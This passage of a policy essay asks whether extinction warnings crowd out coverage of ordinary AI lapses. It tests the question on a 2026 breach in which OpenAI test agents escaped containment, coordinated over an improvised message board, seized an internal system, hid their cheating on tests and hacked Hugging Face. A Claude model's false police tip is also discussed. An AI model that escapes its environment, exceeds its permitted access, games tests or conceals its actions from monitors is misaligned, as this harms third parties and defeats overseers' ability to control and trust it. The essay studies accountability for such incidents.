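The obvious way to analyse the results is to check whether stories about lapses become rarer in weeks with more stories about extinction. This would probably show the opposite even if crowding out were real, because a dramatic break-in produces both kinds of story. Suppose, in an invented example, that the severity of the week's worst incident determines the number of warning stories, and that every five warning stories displace one story about a lapse:

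*warning stories = 10 × severity*

*lapse stories = 10 × severity − 0.2 × warning stories*

A week with a severity of 1 has 10 warning stories and 8 lapse stories. A week with a severity of 10 has 100 warning stories and 80 lapse stories. Comparing the weeks suggests that each additional warning story brings 0.8 more lapse stories, but the warnings reduced the number of lapse stories about the serious incident from 100 to 80.

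The error can also favour the critics. In a week without incidents, an editor may fill the space with essays about extinction. Warnings then rise as stories about lapses fall, even though the essays did not displace any of those stories. Adjusting for the severity of incidents would help only if researchers could measure it without relying on the news.

An event study reduces the problem by examining coverage before and after a sudden warning that no incident prompted. The extinction statement of 30 May 2023 is a good candidate. Coxon's resignation is less suitable because it followed the summer's break-ins.

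Researchers would compare failures disclosed between one and three weeks before the warning with those disclosed in the two weeks after it, counting only the first week of coverage for each. They should use failures with a legal deadline for disclosure and group them by that deadline, since companies can choose when to release other bad news. Data breaches that did not involve AI would show what else had changed. An invented result might look like this:

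| Type of failure | Covered before the warning | Covered after | Change in points | Change compared with other data breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data breaches without AI | 25% | 24% | −1 | – |
| Undramatic AI failures | 30% | 22% | −8 | −7 |
| AI lapses that resemble the danger in the warning | 40% | 55% | +15 | +16 |

These figures would suggest that the warning reduced coverage of undramatic AI failures and increased coverage of those that resembled the danger it described. If coverage of both had risen, that would instead suggest that the warning made reporters more interested in AI failures generally. The comparison with ordinary data breaches could understate crowding out, because an extinction warning may reduce coverage of those too.

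There have been few suitable warnings, so one unusual week could determine the result. To check for this, researchers could repeat the analysis with a thousand sets of randomly chosen dates in place of the warning dates. If 200 of those sets showed a difference as large as the real one, the study would be weak evidence that the warnings had changed anything.

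## The Hugging Face breach of 2026 as a test

The Hugging Face breach left an unusually full public record of what a company's staff knew beforehand, how people described the failure and what officials did about it. That record is enough to check whether some of the five predictions look plausible, though one incident can't replace a study of many failures.

### What OpenAI's staff saw and decided

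In July 2026, OpenAI's models left a test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was measuring how well they could hack. For accountability, the decisions staff made in the preceding weeks matter more than the models' methods. The dates below come from OpenAI's August technical report and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

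| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and sees agents gaining forbidden access to the internet |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff trace the activity to a hacking test and advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After another alert, staff discover that agents have taken control of an internal system, and shut it down |
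| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the breach affected OpenAI's data |
| 19–20 July | After a further alert, OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

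On 27 June the staff on call let the test continue even though they had found the message board, which looks like a clear lapse. But they may not have known that another team had seen much the same thing a month earlier. If they didn't know, most of the fault lies with whoever should have made sure such reports reached them, and blaming the staff on call would make them a moral crumple zone.

The restart on 7 July is harder to excuse. By then OpenAI knew that agents in a hacking test had taken over one of its internal systems. In fairness to OpenAI, staff had closed the routes they knew about and reported the flaw to the software's developer, and the agents then got out through a different flaw that nobody had known about. But agents that have broken out once are likely to try again, and OpenAI could have waited until its leaders understood how the agents were cooperating. Senator Josh Hawley,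 who opened an inquiry in September, called it reckless that testing continued after staff had detected the behaviour (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*).

OpenAI had also switched off some safeguards so that the tests would show the models' full capabilities. This is a reasonable way to measure a dangerous ability if the isolation works. The technical report concludes that the guardrails in OpenAI's products would have flagged the breach as unsafe, so the company had suitable detection tools but was not using them where the risk was greatest.

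OpenAI was late to tell Hugging Face about the break-in, as critics often say AI companies are with victims. The delay came almost entirely from the time OpenAI took to detect what had happened. It told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, but by then the break-in had been over for a week, and Hugging Face had already found it and gone to the FBI.

The agents made detection harder. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and helped to investigate the breach, told a Senate hearing that the agents had spent days trying to hide their cheating on the tests (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Their concealment is evidence about the technology as well as the company. But it doesn't explain the decisions of 27 June and 7 July, because by both dates staff had seen through enough of it to know that something was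 wrong.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* quotes the closest thing to an admission in the technical report, that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI did not name a team or manager who should have responded, and it said it was still reviewing how it handles such incidents.

### Warning shot, rogue agent or control failure

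OpenAI described the breach as a major event from the start. Its first announcement, on 21 July, called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Klonick, *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, 2026). Three days later a spokesperson called it "an important moment for AI safety", according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The phrase "warning shot" followed in August.

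CyberScoop reported that OpenAI had by then concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security. OpenAI said that what it had learned applied to the whole industry. That is probably true, since every developer struggles with alignment, but describing the breach as an alignment failure also makes OpenAI look less unusual than blaming its own poor security would.

Klonick, a law professor, sorted the early reactions into three groups. Some were impressed, including Hugging Face's chief executive, who found it "quite mind-blowing" that the agents had done all this by themselves. Others were alarmed. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against extinction risk, compared the most advanced models to biological weapons and again called for an international ban on superintelligence. Security specialists mostly blamed OpenAI. Dan Guido of the security firm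 Trail of Bits called the breach "a containment failure with the safeties turned off".

These groups overlapped more than the distraction argument suggests. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, an unusually alarmed review of the technical report, complained that OpenAI regarded the problem as "mostly prosaic" when it was not. It also objected that the company had published almost nothing about what its employees were thinking. A reviewer who thought OpenAI was underestimating the larger danger was also asking for operational accountability.

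Representative Greg Casar similarly called for both mandatory disclosure of security incidents and international cooperation to prevent "absolute disaster", in a post that Kahn and Forlini quoted within a day of OpenAI's announcement. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told the Senate, "These are our warning shots," and recommended independent evaluations and closer monitoring during training and testing.

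Groups that mainly campaign against corporate power also avoided calling the breach a routine security failure. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (Branch, 2026) called it "more than an isolated technical failure". *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), an open letter from the consumer group Public Citizen, described a "historic inflection point" and asked for an investigation and binding standards. The campaigners evidently expected that presenting the breach as a bigger story would produce more scrutiny.

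Klonick expected the wrong kind of regulation to follow. OpenAI's apology, Klonick wrote, "doubles as an advertisement", an example of what the historian Lee Vinsel calls "criti-hype", criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims. Lawmakers who believe the machine is too powerful will want an off switch, which doesn't make a company isolate its tests properly or disclose its failures. Klonick wanted mandatory incident reports, independent audits of containment, security standards for internal tests and clear liability for harm to third parties.

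The main example was the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran unveiled the day after OpenAI's disclosure. Lieu argued for it in the language critics dislike. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from his office, describes models that "went rogue" and roamed the internet. But by Klonick's own account, the bill would also make large AI companies report safety incidents, with penalties of up to $20 million a day. Incident reporting is the first item on Klonick's list, so in this case fear of rogue machines helped put forward one of the measures it was supposed to displace.

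Klonick's case is stronger for laws that already exist. California, New York and Illinois each require developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents". LawAI, an institute that studies law and AI, found it "far from clear" whether the breach triggered those duties. The breach exposed credentials and private code and led the victim to call the FBI, making it about as serious as any AI incident until then. California's legislators were concerned about catastrophe and still required reports, but they defined the incidents mainly in terms of mass casualties and enormous losses. Their concern seems to have produced a requirement that may not cover the best-known AI incident of the year.

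### Letters, subpoenas and a hearing

Officials began to act about two weeks after the disclosure and were still opening inquiries in the autumn.

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 3 August | 15 state attorneys general | Letter asking OpenAI to preserve records |
| 24 August | Alabama's attorney general | Subpoena in a consumer-protection investigation |
| 8 September | Senator Hawley's subcommittee | Inquiry opened, with 16 questions due by 1 October |
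| 29 September | A non-profit, LASST | Lawsuit asking for a court order against OpenAI |
| 30 September | Hawley's subcommittee | Public hearing |
| 30 September | FTC | News reports of a formal investigation |
| 1 October | California's attorney general | Subpoena in an investigation opened in September |
| 15 October | FTC | News report that it had demanded documents |
| 2 November | Delaware's justice department | News report of a subpoena |

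These steps differ greatly in force. The August letter, organised by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), asked OpenAI to keep 11 categories of material, including anything about staff who had wanted more safeguards. It also demanded that the company protect whistleblowers and stop tests of this kind until it could show it could control them. A letter can't compel any of that, but a company that destroys records after receiving one risks penalties if the matter later goes to court.

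The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) contains 16 requests and compels OpenAI to hand over documents. The company must identify every employee involved in the tests, describe the safety measures it had in place, name everyone who had raised a concern about the safety of testing, and produce documents showing the harm to anyone affected. Critics fear that the public will forget to ask these questions.

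Yet the officials who sent these demands used plenty of language about catastrophe and AI agency. Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird said, "The AI weaponized itself, which is extremely scary," in the same statement that accused OpenAI of playing down the breach. Alabama Attorney General Steve Marshall spoke of "rogue AI" when he announced his subpoena, and said the breach showed that people's worst fears were "not just theoretical" (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). Hawley raised the hacking and "existential risk" together in his letter to Altman, according to CyberScoop. In all three cases, the alarming language introduced a demand for company records or answers.

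Hawley wrote to Altman on the day Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, so Coxon's thread probably did not prompt the inquiry. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI* (2026) reported that other senators made separate requests for information that week.

Zweifel-Keegan reported that the FTC is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR. The investigation reportedly concerns agents that leave their test environments, the controls on those agents and the handling of consumer data. METR's inclusion is awkward for OpenAI because METR was one of the two outside organisations that assessed the agents' behaviour for the company. By mid-October the FTC had demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026).

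Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* describes California's subpoena as part of a broader investigation into the cybersecurity risks of OpenAI's models, and Duball reported that the state wanted more detail about how the company secures them. The Delaware Department of Justice opened its own probe a month later. Baker (2026) pointed out in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* that the department had approved OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company a year before, which gives it an interest in how the company has behaved since.

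None of these steps appears to have led to a penalty by early December, though an investigation can still end in a fine, a settlement or a lawsuit. In Bovens's terms, several forums have asked OpenAI to explain itself, but none has yet announced a judgement. Altman declined Hawley's invitation to testify, and the company's written answers were not due until the day after the hearing, so the senators had to rely on outside experts.

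OpenAI did face some consequences sooner. By late August it had paused some work on its models and delayed the release of a new one, Astra, while it reviewed its safety practices. These measures may have been wise, but OpenAI chose them itself and could also decide when to end them.

TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* reported that the outside researchers who reviewed the breach treated earlier incidents in training and the company's response as outside their scope. The most independent account available therefore covers the agents' actions more thoroughly than the managers' actions. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues warned about that imbalance. The documents Alabama subpoenaed could correct it, if the state ever publishes them.

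### Why hacking laws fit poorly

As Paul Ohm told the subcommittee, the main federal hacking law requires intent, which may make it difficult to prosecute anyone for the breach. Had an OpenAI employee broken into Hugging Face to steal test answers, prosecutors could have used the employee's messages and search history to prove intent. Because an agent did it, they would have to find a person who intended the agent to enter Hugging Face. OpenAI had tried to keep the agents off the internet, which suggests that no one did.

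OpenAI meant the agents to attack practice targets. A prosecutor might argue that it therefore intended hacking, citing the company's own description, quoted by the attorneys general, of tests that prompt models "to pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths". But someone who practises shooting without checking what lies behind the target may be very careless, yet doesn't intend to hit a neighbour. Calling the agent a tool, as the FTC's chair did, also does little to establish intent, because a tool has no intentions and its owner may not have had the necessary one.

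Lieu's office observed that if a human had done what the agents did, it would be a felony. The gap arises because the offense also requires a particular state of mind, which neither the agents nor their makers clearly had.

Ohm told senators that states could still use negligence and product liability against OpenAI, and that federal and state laws against unfair or deceptive practices might also apply. These laws generally don't require proof that someone intended a break-in, which is probably why Alabama is investigating under its Deceptive Trade Practices Act. Ohm expected "a lot of confusing case law" from relying on existing laws and would prefer a new statute.

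Ohm urged lawmakers to consider strict liability when an agent causes death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. As far as anyone has reported, the Hugging Face breach caused none of these, so his proposal would leave it to the older laws. Hawley's version, "if you break it, you pay for it", would cover more incidents, but he offered it as a principle and not as the text of a bill.

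A private lawsuit may provide an earlier answer on whether a company can violate a hacking law through an agent it failed to contain. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued under California's computer-access law and asked the court to forbid OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, but did not seek damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". If the judge rules on that question, the decision will matter well beyond this breach, although it would bind few other courts.

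### The June inquiry and two smaller incidents

On 12 June, about a month before the breach, OpenAI received a subpoena about different harms. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe from massive coalition* described an investigation by 42 state attorneys general, led by Letitia James of New York. They asked about advertising, OpenAI's methods for keeping people engaged, its handling of minors and health data, and sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree with users. OpenAI promised to respond "constructively", according to PBS's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026).

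This inquiry is the best place to look for displacement, since the same offices might have had to choose between protecting children from a chatbot and investigating an escaped agent. If all 42 attorneys general represent states, at least 7 of the 15 who signed the August letter also joined the June inquiry, since there are only 50 states. Florida's attorney general pursued both subjects. The ABA Journal's *State attorneys general open investigation into OpenAI, company says* reported that his June lawsuit against OpenAI included a claim that it had marketed ChatGPT to children. Two months later, he signed the letter about the breach.

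It is unclear whether the June inquiry continued at the same pace. A lack of news would prove little, because attorneys general usually gather documents privately and may say nothing for a year. Florida's example shows only that an office can start two matters, not that it can finish both, since signing a letter takes far less work than reading a company's files. A good sign of crowding out would be if offices working on both subjects slowed their chatbot work after August while offices that had joined only the June inquiry did not. That still would not show that extinction warnings were responsible, because the breach itself created the extra work.

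The FTC's investigation reportedly covers both escaped agents and consumer data, and the same documents may help with both. This suggests that, at some agencies, work on one subject need not take staff away from the other.

If attention to catastrophe had reduced interest in ordinary lapses, we would expect little complaint about smaller incidents in which an AI system did something foolish and nearly harmless. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reported that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to government agencies. In July, one model had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip ended up in spam, but the police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude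 AI submits a false tip* (2026).

The police complained about a delay, a purely operational matter, a few weeks after Coxon's warning had filled the news. They could complain only because Anthropic had told them. Otherwise, they would have continued to regard the tip as spam. The case therefore shows that a public body will still object to a minor lapse once it knows about one, and that its knowledge can depend entirely on the company.

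Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's welfare and health payments, also received late notice of an AI incident. Like the Philadelphia police, it is a public body with officials who can demand an explanation and journalists who report on it. A fair comparison of the two cases requires knowing when each company first had evidence of what its model had done and when it told the agency. The time before a company finds a problem reflects its monitoring, while any time after that reflects a decision to wait. In the Hugging Face case, the first period lasted a week and the second was very short. The Philadelphia complaint doesn't separate the two periods, so it is hard to tell how much of the two-month delay Anthropic could have avoided by giving notice as soon as it found the problem.

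### Scoring the five predictions

| Prediction | What the case offers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Concern about present harms stays level | The share of Americans who expected AI to harm their daily lives hardly moved between March and September | Consistent |
| Unrelated, undramatic failures lose share of coverage | No suitable count of stories | Untested |
| Lapses that resemble the catastrophe gain coverage | News outlets reported even minor activity by stray agents | Consistent, but with no baseline |
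| Agency language reduces blame for the company | Officials who used it still blamed OpenAI | Weak evidence against |
| Agencies with fixed staff drop old cases for new ones | State offices took on the breach, but what they set aside is unknown | Untested |

The polling result is only a loose fit, because Quinnipiac did not follow the same people.

Coverage of later incidents fits the third prediction. After the breach, Reuters reported that investigators had found unauthorised messages from agents on more than ten other websites, including wikis and university link shorteners. TechSpot described the activity as closer to spam than hacking, yet put "more rogue AI activity" in its headline. A year earlier, a few odd wiki pages would probably have attracted little interest. However, the prediction concerns warnings, and here an actual break-in had made reporters curious. A proper test would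 need similar episodes from before July, but the press may have ignored them so completely that nobody can count them.

The case supports the fourth prediction least. Bird, Marshall and Lieu all spoke as though the AI had acted by itself, and they all wanted OpenAI to answer for it. But unlike someone who saw only the headline, they had staff who could study the details and a practical reason to focus on OpenAI, because nobody can subpoena an AI agent. The case therefore justifies lowering confidence in that prediction only slightly, perhaps from 60 to 55 percent.

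The data needed to test the last prediction are missing, and no attorney general is known to have made escaped AI agents their top priority, as the FBI's leaders did with terrorism. Without such an order, even complete staffing records from these offices would test the prediction only weakly.

### What would have happened without the alarm

Official scrutiny of OpenAI increased while extinction warnings were at their most prominent, which seems to count against the distraction argument. Before Coxon resigned, the attorneys general had sent one joint letter and one subpoena. In the eight weeks afterwards, two more states served subpoenas, the FTC demanded documents and the Senate held a hearing.

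Official scrutiny might have increased anyway. Investigations take time to begin, and OpenAI's technical report had given officials plenty to ask about only two weeks before the resignation. In September there were also new incidents and a report that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings. Three states had served subpoenas by early November, but the record doesn't show how many would have done so without the alarm. If only one would have, the alarm helped, and if six would have, it crowded out three.

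The breach also produced much of the alarm, so its seriousness could explain both the talk of catastrophe and the subpoenas. To tell whether the talk itself influenced the subpoenas, researchers would need to compare this breach with a similar one that people discussed without mentioning extinction, and no such breach exists.

Hugging Face was also an unusual victim. It hosts more than a million models and datasets, and its customers include the company that attacked it. It had the skill to detect the intrusion, the confidence to disclose it before knowing who was responsible, and enough readers for its account to matter. According to Axios, the agents also got into the accounts of a customer of another company, Modal Labs, and a user of a service that OpenAI did not name. The public knows almost nothing about those victims. Framing can't explain this, because they were hit in the same incident,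 which was framed the same way for every victim. The difference probably has more to do with a victim's size and whether it can speak for itself.

That makes the breach a poor test for crowding out, because Eisensee and Strömberg found that competing news hardly mattered for the largest disasters. Crowding out is more likely among the many agent incidents that may never become public, which worried Senator Andy Kim at the September hearing.
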